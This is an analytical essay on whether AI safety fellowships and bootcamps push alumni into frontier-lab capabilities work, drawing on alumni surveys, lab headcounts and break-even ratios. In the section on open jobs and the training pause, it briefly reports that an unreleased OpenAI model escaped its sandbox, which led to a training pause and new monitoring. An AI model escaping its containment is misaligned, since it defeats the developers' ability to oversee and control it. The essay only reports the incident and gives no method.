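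Automation could make the skills that training programs teach more or less valuable. AI can increasingly do the work taught in bootcamps on building and debugging models, but fellowships that develop research judgment may be teaching a more valuable skill than before. If AI takes over the routine work, labs may also hire fewer trainees for capabilities jobs, but those they do hire are more likely to make important decisions.

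## How many people trained for safety end up in capabilities work?

The lowest published figure is 1.4%, and the most recent implies a share closer to 10%. Both are MATS's own figures for its alumni. Outside checks are rare. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programs for *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) and found that only two publish the response rate behind their career claims.

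### The published counts

Of the 72 alumni who answered MATS's 2024 survey, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) or control (limiting the damage if they don't). Another 29% did alignment research independently. One person, or 1.4%, worked on capabilities. Kidd later estimated that about 2% of all alumni did capabilities work at frontier labs. In a 2026 forum comment, someone from MATS wrote that alumni in safety jobs outnumbered those in capabilities jobs by 8 to 1.

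Christopher Clay covered more programs. He went through the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that around 30 of them were at frontier labs without being explicitly on a safety team.

Two other programs have published career figures. On the last day of its May–June 2026 bootcamp, ARENA asked the 26 people who finished about their career plans. BlueDot Impact looked up the 2022 participants in its alignment course two years later.

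| Record | Who it covers | Safety work | Capabilities work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 alumni, a 46% response | 78%, as they described it themselves | 1.4% |
| Kidd's later estimate | All MATS alumni | About 80% | About 2%, frontier labs only |
| MATS career data, 2026 | Employed MATS alumni, number not given | 8 for every 1 in capabilities | 1 for every 8 in safety |
| Clay's count | 647 people from nine fellowships | Most of them, on a quick judgment | About 4.5%, at frontier labs outside safety teams |
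| ARENA, June 2026 | 26 participants | 6 with jobs lined up, 19 applying or planning to | None, by their stated plans |
| BlueDot's 2022 course, checked in 2024 | 342 participants | 123 | Not counted |

The ratio of 8 to 1 doesn't fit the other figures. If about 80% of alumni work in safety, it implies that 10% work in capabilities, five times Kidd's estimate. People building AI at companies other than frontier labs could account for some of the difference. The ratio also covers only people with jobs, so it leaves out independent researchers. Applied to the 49% who had safety jobs in 2024, it would imply that about 6% were in capabilities.

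The ARENA and BlueDot records don't show how many participants went into capabilities work. ARENA's figures cover only what participants intended to do, and all six people with safety jobs lined up had secured them before the course began. BlueDot's count doesn't show what the other 219 participants were doing, and some of them may have been building models. BlueDot now advertises that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters found no definition of that term.

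A newer MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, received 123 responses. The published analysis groups alumni by type of employer, so it doesn't distinguish safety researchers from capabilities engineers at the same lab.

### Why the figures differ

Chance could explain much of the spread. The 95% confidence interval for the 2024 survey's one case among 72 people runs from almost zero to about 7.5%, which includes even Clay's 4.5%.

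The 46% response rate adds to the uncertainty. About 85 alumni didn't answer, and those who took capabilities jobs may be reluctant to tell the program that trained them for safety. If 10% of the non-respondents worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni would have been 6%.

Clay avoided this problem by using profiles, but he had to guess what people did from what they wrote about themselves. He worked quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment, and called the results directional. His 4.5% could be too high as a measure of capabilities work, because a lab employee outside the safety teams may be a lawyer or a policy adviser. It could also be too low for technical programs, because it includes alumni of GovAI, Talos and IAPS, which prepare people mainly for policy work, and Tarbell, which trains journalists. If none of those four programs' alumni were among the 30, the share for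 the other five fellowships would be closer to 7%.

The share of alumni in capabilities work also depends on how long ago they trained. If 2% of the alumni in safety jobs move to capabilities each year and nobody moves back, the share who have moved will be 2% after one year and almost 10% after five. A program that grows quickly will keep reporting low figures because most of its alumni are recent. People in the field say this drift can begin when graduates apply for safety and capabilities jobs at the same time and take what they get. Some MATS scholars reportedly joked that they would have to work on capabilities if they couldn't get a safety job.

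### Who decides what counts as safety work?

People probably disagree most about the jobs at AI companies that alumni themselves call safety jobs. Kidd estimated that 22% of all MATS alumni do safety work at for-profit companies, and he accepted that a critic might call some of it "safetywashing", work that mainly makes a company look responsible.

By Kidd's figures, 80% of alumni work in safety and 2% work on capabilities at frontier labs, a ratio of 40 to 1. If a stricter judge counted about a third of the company safety jobs, held by 7% of alumni, as capabilities work, the split would be 73% to 9%, or about 8 to 1. The apparent leakage would more than quadruple without anyone changing jobs.

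Job titles don't help much in telling safety work from capabilities work. Gabriel Wu, one of the people profiled in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, is a "member of technical staff (alignment)" at OpenAI. Without "alignment", his title wouldn't show which kind of work he does. Even MATS had to correct its 2024 survey with an erratum about alumni working on pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from vast amounts of text.

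Even knowing exactly what someone does may not settle whether it is safety or capabilities work. Kidd told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it as safety work, to steer models toward what people want. It also made the models much more useful, which helped bring about ChatGPT and the rush of investment that followed, so it may have been one of the most important capabilities advances of its time.

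Kidd was unsure whether it had sped up capabilities unnecessarily. He thought someone else would have developed it before long, which applies the replaceability argument to an idea instead of a job.

Safety work varies a lot in how much it contributes to capabilities. An engineer who tests whether a finished model can help build a weapon contributes much less to the next model's abilities than one who trains a model to follow instructions. Taking Kidd's remark literally would make the count meaningless, because every safety researcher would also count as a capabilities researcher. A useful alumni survey would ask what people worked on over the past year and have someone outside the program classify the answers.

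### The workshop recruit who joined OpenAI

Between 2018 and 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, used workshops called AIRCS (AI Risk for Computer Scientists) to find recruits. One workshop helper later described the participant they had most clearly influenced, who seemed quite uninterested in AI safety when their conversations began but had decided to work on it by the end. A few months later the participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and was still doing so when the helper told the story.

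The helper called this "paradoxical impact", after drugs that act on the right part of the body but in the wrong direction. A recruiter spends a few hours with someone who then works for decades, so she has a lot of influence over their career but knows very little about what they will do with it. The helper also worried that people who change careers after a few conversations may be more easily confused about strategy than most.

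The story is good evidence that the route exists. The recruit wasn't in machine learning before, so it is hard to argue that they would have joined OpenAI anyway, though the later AI boom might have drawn them in.

The story is much weaker evidence of how common such cases are. If 2% of the people won over at workshops end up in capabilities, there is a 2% chance that a given helper's clearest success is one of them. But with 50 helpers, there is a 64% chance that at least one has a story like this, and people tend to repeat such stories. The story also doesn't show that the workshops did harm on balance. The helper guessed that they had been net positive, and thought they had failed more by achieving little than by making things worse.

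OpenAI had a better reputation among safety researchers at the time of the workshops than it does now. Kidd acknowledged that some companies hiring MATS alumni today may also lose their good reputations, so a placement that a program now counts as a success could look like a mistake in five years.

### Would they have entered AI anyway?

The share of alumni in capabilities work doesn't measure p, the chance that the program is the reason a trainee does such work, because some of those alumni would have done it anyway and the program may have drawn others away from it. If 2% of alumni work on capabilities and 5% of the same people would have done so without the program, the program has reduced the number of people in capabilities work.

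MATS's main evidence on this point is the background of its scholars, which Kidd cited in his 2023 defense. MATS also asked the scholars in its winter 2023–24 program what they might have done that winter without it, and 24% named independent alignment research without a mentor. (They could choose several answers.)

Kidd has said that MATS aims more to speed up people already heading into safety work than to convert others to it. He thinks most scholars would realistically otherwise apply for a grant, move to a city with a research community and hope that a mentor answers their emails. That explains how they would have reached safety work without MATS, but not whether they would have learned to train large models or come to a lab's attention.

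Thirty percent of MATS alumni said in a survey that they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters highlights this finding, which supports the idea that many would have entered the field anyway. She suspects that MATS may be reporting the results of its selection process as effects of the program. If she is right, MATS deserves less credit for the 80% of alumni in safety and less blame for those in capabilities.

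Data from BlueDot's 2022 course roughly separate the two kinds of trainee. When the course began, 18 of the 342 participants worked on AI safety, and two years later 123 did. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had expressed no interest in it, and the organizers believe that most of them wouldn't be in it without the course. By the organizers' reckoning, then, the course drew in about a fifth of the newcomers. If the same proportion held among alumni who went into capabilities work, and 5% of all alumni did so, p would be about 1%. Nobody has checked whether it holds, and people from other careers may be more or less likely to end up at a lab.

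The entry claim fails for the converts and for anyone else whom a program brings from a field unrelated to AI. ARENA advertises in fairly narrow channels and selects for people likely to pursue safety, but its 2026 cohort included academics with backgrounds in epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. A doctorate in particle physics shows that someone could learn machine learning, but it doesn't show that she was going to.

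Training can make even people already in AI better at the work or help them learn it sooner. Participants in the ARENA bootcamp rated their confidence in building an agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, at 2.9 out of 10 before the course and 7.6 after it. They estimated that learning all the material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks instead of five.

Taken at face value, that is a gain of less than five weeks, or about a tenth of a year's work if the trainee joins a lab. Suppose the course also makes her 10% more productive in her first year there, after which her colleagues without the training catch up. She would have become a capabilities engineer anyway, so the program has added only roughly a fifth of a year's output. That is about 2% of her output over a ten-year career, far less than the program adds by training someone who would otherwise never have entered AI.

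The time saved could be an underestimate, though. One participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation for the learning "to actually happen". Without the program, someone like that would not have studied diligently for nine weeks.

Training also makes people easier to hire. In the 2025 MATS survey, 32 respondents credited the program with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. A reference could help a lab find a strong candidate it would otherwise have overlooked, even though it doesn't improve the candidate's engineering skills.

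### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

None of the 17 programs that Thomas-Walters audited has published a comparison of its participants with people who didn't take part. Yet most reject the great majority of applicants and keep the applicants' scores and contact details. She proposes comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed, a method called regression discontinuity.

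Suppose a program ranks applicants by a score x and offers places to those above a cutoff c. Let Y be 1 if a person does capabilities work at a frontier lab 18 months later and 0 otherwise, and let D be 1 if the person took part. Some people decline their places and others get in from a waiting list, so the effect of the program on people near the cutoff is the jump in Y divided by the jump in D:

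$$\tau = \frac{\lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid x]}{\lim_{x \downarrow c} E[D \mid x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[D \mid x]}.$$

For example, suppose that 80% of those just above the line take part, against 10% of those just below it, and that 4% of the first group and 6% of the second end up in capabilities work. Then τ is −2/70, or about −3 percentage points, and the program has kept people out of capabilities work. A positive τ would support the critics. Thomas-Walters proposes full-time safety work after 18 months as the outcome, and researchers could measure both that and capabilities work from public profiles.

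The method works only if people on either side of the admissions cutoff are alike, and the evidence on selection suggests they are. MATS (2026) analyzed its own admissions and found that the information in applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict admission but had almost no relation to those ratings.

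About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 program. Staff sent the 600 or so with the highest scores to the mentors, who ranked the people they wanted, and about 120 received offers. Applicants just above the staff cutoff almost never got a place, so D barely jumps there and researchers would learn nothing from comparing applicants on either side of it, even though it has the advantage of depending on a single score. They would have to use the individual mentors' cutoffs instead, comparing the lowest-ranked people each mentor accepted with the 63 on the waiting list and others ranked close behind.

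Rejected applicants also get training later. Some reapply, and according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of the 2026 applicants had applied before. Others go to a different program, and in Clay's data about a fifth of fellows had done more than one fellowship. If accepted and rejected applicants end up with similar training, comparing them will show little difference even when training has a large effect.

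A bigger difficulty is that capabilities placements are rare. A simple comparison needs about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a program raises the share in safety work from 50% to 80%. It needs nearly 600 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5% in the share doing capabilities work, and regression discontinuity usually needs more. No single cohort is close to that size. Thomas-Walters suggests pooling several programs, but the pool would probably have to include several years of applicants as well.

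In a discussion of her proposal, Kidd objected to going further and choosing scholars by lottery. He argued that MATS depends on volunteer mentors who want the strongest people, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, which is a long time if advanced AI is only years away. Thomas-Walters replied that looking back at past applicants doesn't require a lottery or take anything away from the current cohort. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving has examined MATS's impact in detail several times but has never published the results.

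A program conducting a retrospective study could run the numbers first and release only the favorable ones. One participant in the discussion recommended publicly registering the definitions and methods in advance and having someone code the outcomes without knowing who had been admitted. Blind coding would be especially valuable for lab jobs, because a coder who doesn't know whether an engineer went through MATS has less reason to give her the benefit of the doubt when deciding if her job is safety work.

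Even a large, well-run study would cover only applicants near the admission cutoff. An organizer from ML4Good, another training program, said that the best three people in a group of fifteen often have more impact than the other twelve combined, and such people rarely come close to rejection. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field without help. That is plausible for applicants who were already looking for a safety job, but less so for a gifted outsider like the young Neel Nanda, and the study would have no similar rejected applicant to compare him with.

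## How has the growth of lab hiring changed the argument?

Kidd defended MATS in May 2023, during a year when OpenAI and Anthropic together grew from about 460 employees to 1,070. By the autumn of 2026 they had about 9,800, even with OpenAI's staff counted as of March. One more engineer is now a much smaller share of their staff, which supports the size claim. But a company that hires this fast may be short of people, and if it can't fill its jobs, an engineer who joins doesn't take a place someone else would have filled.

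### From hundreds of staff to thousands

The Information reported at the time that OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 by late that year, while Anthropic grew from 85 to 300. Anthropic's later figures are the most reliable in the series because the company disclosed them when it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German investment site, cites the prospectus for about 940 staff at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) gives roughly 2,300 for the end of 2025.

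The recent OpenAI figures are less reliable. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) relayed a March report in the Financial Times that the company would grow from about 4,500 to 8,000 people by the end of the year. The newspaper relied on two unnamed sources. Two months earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI would hire more slowly, so its plans may have changed again.

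There is little public data on Google DeepMind's headcount. A rough estimate from autumn 2025 put it at about 6,700, growing by 40% a year. But the same estimate put OpenAI's headcount at 7,400, far above the figure of 4,500 from half a year later, so the DeepMind figure could also be much too high.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 | – |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 | – |
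| End of 2024 | – | About 940 | – |
| Autumn 2025 | – | About 2,000 | Perhaps 6,700 |
| End of 2025 | – | About 2,300 | – |
| March 2026 | About 4,500 | – | – |
| September 2026 | – | About 5,300 | – |
| End of 2026 | 8,000 (reported plan) | – | – |

OpenAI plans to add an average of 12 people a day, according to Vedomosti's *OpenAI планирует почти удвоить штат сотрудников до конца года* (2026). At that rate, it would add as many people in about a month as it employed in February 2023. Anthropic grew by about 11 people a day over the first nine months of 2026.

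Many of these people don't build models. *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, a report from the company's research institute, puts the technical share of its staff at 56%, down from 61% a year earlier. Sales, finance and recruitment grew faster than technical roles, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Applied to the prospectus figures, those shares imply that Anthropic's technical staff grew from about 1,200 to about 3,000 in the year to September 2026, and that slightly more than half of the people it added were technical.

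Sci-Tech Today's *How Many People Work In Anthropic Statistics By Revenue And Region (2026)* (2026) points to a lower share of technical hires. It uses data from Revelio Labs, a workforce-tracking firm, which estimates that 623 of 1,948 hires between January and July 2026, about a third, were technical and 414 were in sales. However, Revelio's headcount for the end of 2024 is 40% above the one in the prospectus, so it may also have misclassified jobs.

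For OpenAI, we have only the Financial Times' list of hiring areas: product development, engineering, research and sales. Some of the engineers will work with customers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* mentions "technical ambassadorship" roles, which help businesses use the company's tools better. An excellent engineer in such a job may contribute little to the next model's abilities, except by bringing in money.

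### How many of those hires could safety programs supply?

MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026. If its winter program is about as large, it trains about 240 people a year. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, the number of researchers MATS sends into the field was growing by 25% a year, while frontier companies doubled or tripled in size. If MATS grew by 25% a year from 2023 to 2026, it would have trained about 120 people in 2023.

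OpenAI and Anthropic added about 610 people in 2023. They would add about 6,500 in 2026, counting Anthropic's growth up to September and assuming OpenAI carries out its plan. If 60% of the added staff were technical in 2023 and 50% are in 2026, technical hires would rise from about 370 to about 3,250.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff added at OpenAI and Anthropic | About 370 | About 3,250 |
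| MATS scholars | About 120 | About 240 |
| Share of the jobs if every scholar took one | 32% | 7% |
| Share if 10% of scholars did | 3% | 0.7% |
| Share if 2% did | 0.6% | 0.15% |

The last two rows roughly span the published rates at which MATS alumni go into capabilities work. All the percentages are somewhat too high because they leave out hiring at Google DeepMind and other labs, as well as hires who replace departing staff. Counting other training programs would raise them. SPAR, a remote, part-time mentorship program, accepted about 300 people in one recent batch. That batch, an ARENA cohort of 26 and a year of MATS scholars would together come to 17% of the technical hires of 2026, if all of them were good enough and wanted the job.

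In 2023, the MATS fellowship was large enough that its scholars' choices could in principle have changed how fast two of the leading labs grew. By 2026, even if MATS scholars had moved to capabilities work en masse, they would have made up only one in fourteen technical hires.

### When the field was small

At the start of 2023, Anthropic, founded by people worried about AI risk, employed nearly a fifth of the two labs' combined staff. Three years later, Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". This is a columnist's rough estimate, but it implies at most a few hundred people, while the labs by then employed many thousands.

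In the early years, the safety community also supplied some of the founders of frontier labs. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* suggested that the central examples of AI safety founders were the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. The post's author preferred a list of research groups, evaluators and training programs, such as Redwood, METR and MATS, that included no frontier labs.

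Some critics in the community argue that if efforts to get people to take AI risk seriously led to the founding of all three labs, those efforts have probably done more harm than good so far.

This charge is against the whole movement and hardly applies to today's training programs. Anthropic was founded in 2021, before MATS first took open applications in the summer of 2022. The charge also depends on what would have happened if the founders hadn't started these labs. Google had a second large AI lab, Google Brain, which it merged with DeepMind in 2023, so it would probably have been a major force in AI even without DeepMind. If Anthropic's founders hadn't started their own company, several of them might have stayed at OpenAI and improved its models. There would have been one fewer competitor, but not necessarily much less talent at the frontier.

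Defenders reply that anyone who counts the movement's harms this broadly must count its benefits just as broadly. The movement also produced a group of people who had worried publicly about advanced AI for years, for reasons other than money, and whom others now consult when they try to understand it. The defenders think that without the movement, the technology would have arrived somewhat later, but people would have thought about it far less by then.

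The reply is right about what to count, but it doesn't show whether the benefits or the harms are larger. That depends on how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because the labs were founded, and on what people would have done with the extra time. If the three labs brought it forward by one year, and hardly anyone outside the movement would have spent that year preparing, the movement did more good than harm. If they brought it forward by ten years, governments and universities might have learned a good deal from weaker systems in that time, even without a safety community to prompt them. Defenders doubt that the acceleration was anywhere near that large, but nobody has measured it, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

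For a program deciding whether to train another cohort, the defense's argument about the future is more useful than its argument about the past. AI now attracts so much commercial money and interest that recruiting for safety will probably speed it up much less than it may have in the past. Joining Anthropic when it already has 5,300 employees is likely to have a much smaller effect than founding a lab in a field of a few hundred people.

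Some trainees will still found companies. The founders post identifies two start-ups from the safety community, Mechanize and Calaveras, that sell datasets or simulated tasks for reinforcement learning, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. The critic in the comments expected many more such start-ups within a year or two, because the business had only recently become very profitable. Lab headcounts don't include these start-ups' staff, and one start-up can speed up several labs by selling to all of them.

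### A smaller share, with perhaps less displacement

Ten extra people were 2.2% of the two labs' staff at the start of 2023 and are about 0.1% now. With the labor elasticity of 0.8 from Douglas and Verstyuk, they would have added six days of progress a year in 2023 and would add seven hours in 2026. Counting every employee as a researcher makes both figures very rough, but the twentyfold drop between them depends mainly on the headcounts. The programs have grown too. MATS takes about twice as many people a year as it did, so its intake has fallen by a factor of about ten relative to the labs' staff.

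Growth has also strengthened the entry claim, because talented people no longer need a safety program to hear about the labs. Researchers have left Google for Anthropic and OpenAI partly for "the riches of an upcoming initial public offering", according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*. Tiền Phong's *Công ty lên sàn chứng khoán* cites an outside estimate that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees held shares worth more than $1 million after its offering. A machine-learning student in 2026 will have read about this wealth. In early 2023, when Anthropic had 85 employees, such a student may well have first met one of them through a safety fellowship.

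Growth could hurt the defense by weakening its substitution claim. Rai reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, while its staff grew a little more than fivefold. With revenue growing so much faster than staff, the company can presumably afford anyone it thinks useful. If it still has too few people, that is probably because too few candidates pass its hiring bar, in which case each one who passes is a net addition.

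Or Anthropic may not want many more people. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that the company says it has hired less per dollar of revenue than earlier large technology companies did, and that it credits its own AI systems for much of the difference.

Even if labs are desperate for staff, the net addition share *a* can't rise above 1, whereas one person's share of the total can keep falling. Suppose *a* was 0.2 in early 2023 and has since reached its maximum. One more willing engineer then raised the two labs' staff by

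$$\frac{0.2}{460} \approx 0.043\%$$

in 2023, and raises it by

$$\frac{1}{9{,}800} \approx 0.010\%$$

now. Her proportional effect has still fallen by about three quarters. But if *a* was only 0.05 in 2023, the two changes almost exactly cancel. So people who thought in 2023 that substitution was nearly perfect have the most to lose if it has since broken down, and they can't simply point to the labs' size to make up for it.

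(The comparison also assumes that an hour's acceleration does as much harm now as it did then. If AI is closer to being dangerous, an hour may cost more.)

An engineer who fills an empty job adds to the lab's output only for the time the job would otherwise have stayed empty. If she stays for four years and the lab would have found someone equally good three months later, she adds a sixteenth of her output there. If the job would have stayed empty for three years, she adds three quarters of it. But this calculation covers only a single lab. When every lab has jobs it can't fill, the person who would have come three months later takes one of those instead, and the frontier labs together have both engineers.

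Fast growth by itself doesn't show that jobs go unfilled. A company with ten good applicants for each post can probably triple in size more easily than one with too few. OpenAI's reported plan to have 8,000 people by December counts slightly against a shortage, because a company that expects to meet such a target will hire someone else if one engineer says no.

### Fewer places for beginners

Most people who finish a training program are early in their careers, and Anthropic's growth has created fewer jobs for them than its total hiring suggests. Junior employees made up 27% of its technical hires in early 2025 and 9% by mid-2026. In April 2026, about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they were hiring less because of AI. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes the finding that postings for juniors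 had fallen "particularly sharply since December 2025".

The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* summarizes an interview with Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. He said an experienced researcher used to need a large team to run experiments, but Claude can now do much of that work. Anthropic therefore looks for people with a great deal of experience, "because the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

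Anthropic sells the product that it says is replacing junior staff, and two of the four people who wrote the report are its own economists. The decline in junior hiring also began before today's coding agents. Shibu reported in *AI Is Dramatically Decreasing Entry-Level Hiring at Big Tech Companies* that new graduates made up only 7% of hires at the largest technology companies in 2024, less than half their share in 2019. So AI may explain only part of the drop at Anthropic.

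Anthropic is still hiring juniors. Their share of technical staff fell from 21% in early 2025 to 14% by mid-2026, but combined with the headcounts, those shares imply that their number rose from about 120 to about 415, or by some 170 a year. Anthropic must have hired more than that, since some juniors will have left or moved up, but probably only a few hundred a year.

MATS alone trains 240 people a year. The programs look tiny compared with total lab hiring but large compared with the number of entry-level jobs at one leading lab, though how large depends on whether Anthropic counts new PhDs as junior. Managers have also chosen to limit these jobs, so their number is roughly fixed, and a bootcamp graduate who gets one has probably displaced another beginner. The substitution claim is stronger for that graduate in 2026 than it was in 2023, though it will probably weaken as she gains the experience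 labs want.

### Open jobs and the training pause

Labs rarely publish how many people apply for each job, so the evidence on shortages comes mostly from their job boards. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), an unofficial tracker, counted 749 open roles at OpenAI on August 21, 2026. That is about two months of recruiting at 12 hires a day, so the count doesn't by itself show a severe shortage. Revelio counted 1,095 open postings at Anthropic, a little over three months of hiring at the company's recent pace.

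The age of some listings is better evidence. The tracker shows OpenAI listings for a software engineer in data acquisition (open for 2.9 years), a researcher in robustness and safety training (3.2 years) and an alignment researcher (2.0 years). Perhaps nobody good enough has accepted, but more likely OpenAI uses each listing to hire many people for the same kind of work. In either case, a strong applicant may not be taking anyone's place, which weakens the substitution claim. The listings would not be useful evidence if OpenAI had simply forgotten to remove them, but a company that recruits this heavily has some reason to keep its job board up to date.

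The evidence of a surplus is better for people who want to enter safety work. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% in the summer of 2025. Many of the applicants it rejected can presumably program and train models, and some will apply to labs, but perhaps few are good enough for the hardest jobs.

OpenAI's safety troubles in the summer of 2026 might have slowed its recruiting. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources toward safety. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach*, reinforcement learning on models intended for release stopped for two weeks, and the largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued.

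There is no sign that hiring stopped too. FirstIn counted the 749 open roles three days after the announcement. One count can't show a trend, and recruiting a researcher takes much longer than two weeks, so a small slowdown could easily have gone unnoticed.

The pause did change which engineers could speed OpenAI up. Some training had to wait until the company moved it to a more secure environment, and reinforcement learning with tools required a new monitoring system for the most capable models. An extra engineer on a run waiting for those safeguards adds very little, but one who gets the monitoring working a week sooner may let training restart that much sooner, even though her job would count as safety work in any alumni survey.

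## How many added capabilities researchers would cancel one added safety researcher?

Any large training program will send some people into capabilities work, so its supporters have to argue that the others do enough good to make up for them. The break-even ratio expresses this argument as a number of people. Let b be the benefit of adding one safety researcher to the field and h the harm of adding one capabilities researcher, with both in the same unit, such as the change in the chance of a catastrophe. The ratio is

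$$B = \frac{b}{h}.$$

If B is 10, ten added capabilities researchers cancel one added safety researcher. If B is 0.5, it takes two added safety researchers to make up for each added capabilities researcher.

### Estimates from 5 to 100

Kidd's 2023 defense of MATS, *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, put B between 5 and 10, meaning that it would take 5 to 10 additional median capabilities researchers to cancel one additional median MATS scholar working on safety. His reasons were that most capabilities research was pointless and that safety had more useful problems nobody had got around to yet. He thought a cohort was very unlikely to produce even one to five capabilities researchers, and that five would cancel at most one of its safety researchers.

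By 2026 someone at MATS thought the ratio was much higher, writing in a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that it was "probably closer to 1:100", but that 1:10 "isn't crazy". The phrases "I now think" and "our alumni" suggest that this was Kidd revising his own estimate, though the writer doesn't explain the change. In a separate online discussion, someone suggested that programs should at least not worsen the existing balance, which they guessed was about 20 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher.

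All of these figures are judgments, because measuring B would require knowing how much one researcher changes the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Longterm Wiki nevertheless summarizes the 2023 figure with the words "MATS estimates", which sounds firmer than Kidd's "we think".

The median capabilities researcher is also an odd standard. If most of them do nothing relevant, the median one does no harm, and no number of them would cancel a safety researcher. The average is more useful because it includes the few whose work is relevant. But a MATS scholar who joins a frontier lab isn't average, because she works on the kind of model that people at MATS worry about. Suppose one capabilities researcher in five does work that brings dangerous AI closer. If it takes ten average capabilities researchers to cancel one safety researcher, it takes only two of those who do such work.

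Kidd's point about easy problems is more convincing. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he lists control, unlearning (making a model forget dangerous knowledge) and several other lines of research that he thinks could still make good use of more people. That doesn't mean there are jobs in which new people could do this research.

### The head-count argument

Another commenter on the grantmaker's post defended training programs with made-up numbers. The commenter supposed there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. If MATS added 500 people to each group, the ratio would become 10,500 to 1,500, or 7 to 1. The commenter considered this a large improvement, even under the very pessimistic assumption that half the program's people go into capabilities.

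The argument is exactly right in one simple model. Suppose dangerous AI arrives when capabilities researchers have completed a fixed amount of work, W, and all that matters is how much safety work people finish before then. If every researcher does one unit of work a year, N_c capabilities researchers take W/N_c years. In that time, N_s safety researchers complete

$$W \times \frac{N_s}{N_c}$$

units, so the outcome depends only on the ratio. In the commenter's example, the amount of safety work rises by 43%, even though dangerous AI arrives about 5% sooner.

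The break-even ratio in this model is simply N_c/N_s, which is 10 before anyone joins. If extra people don't increase output in proportion to their numbers, it becomes

$$B = \frac{N_c}{N_s} \times \frac{e_s}{e_c},$$

where e_c is the labor elasticity of capabilities research and e_s is that of safety work. If a shortage of chips holds e_c down to one third and e_s is 0.8, B is 24. If e_c is 0.8 but new safety researchers achieve little because nobody has time to supervise them, so that e_s is 0.1, B is only 1.25. The 2023 and 2026 estimates could both be reasonable under different assumptions about these elasticities, and nobody has estimated e_s.

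The ratio of 10 to 1 may also be wrong. Kidd estimates that 2,000 to 4,000 people work full-time on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic together have about 9,800 employees, so even if we counted them all as capabilities researchers, there would be only 2.5 to 5 for each safety worker. Adding other companies would raise the ratio, and so would using Olson's smaller estimate, that the safety field would fit on one transatlantic flight.

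A better ratio doesn't prove a better outcome because it doesn't measure how much each person contributes. Suppose most of the 10,000 capabilities researchers do unimportant work, as Kidd believed, but the 500 new ones join frontier labs and each contribute ten times the average. The new ones then count as 5,000 average researchers, for a total of 15,000 against 1,500 on the safety side. The head count ratio improves to 7 to 1, but the ratio weighted by contribution is still 10 to 1, so the program would have done no good.

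Few supporters of safety training would want to fund a program that sent 900 people into capabilities and 100 into safety. It would also be an improvement by head count, though, because it would lower the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers from 10 to about 9.9.

The simple model also assumes that adding people always gets more safety work done in the same time. In a forum reply collected on *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Garrett Baker objected with the software engineers' line that nine women can't make a baby in one month. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away and one essential line of safety research takes 9.8 years, however many people work on it. In the commenter's example, the extra capabilities researchers would bring dangerous AI forward to about 9.5 years from now. That research would then come too late, even though the field as a whole had done 43% more work.

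MATS has acknowledged the tradeoff. Kidd wrote in a 2023 post that MATS was trying to do as much safety research in parallel as was prudent, and that slower, more careful work would make more sense if advanced AI were further away.

The commenter also thought it was probably good for capabilities researchers to know more about safety, because they might change sides if they saw new evidence. They might also use what they learned about models to make the models more powerful.

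### Are safety researchers replaceable too?

The symmetry objection to the replaceability defense is that if a lab can replace a capabilities engineer with someone almost as good, a safety organization can presumably do the same with a safety researcher. Anyone who discounts the harm graduates do in capabilities jobs because others would have done the work should therefore also discount the good graduates do in safety jobs.

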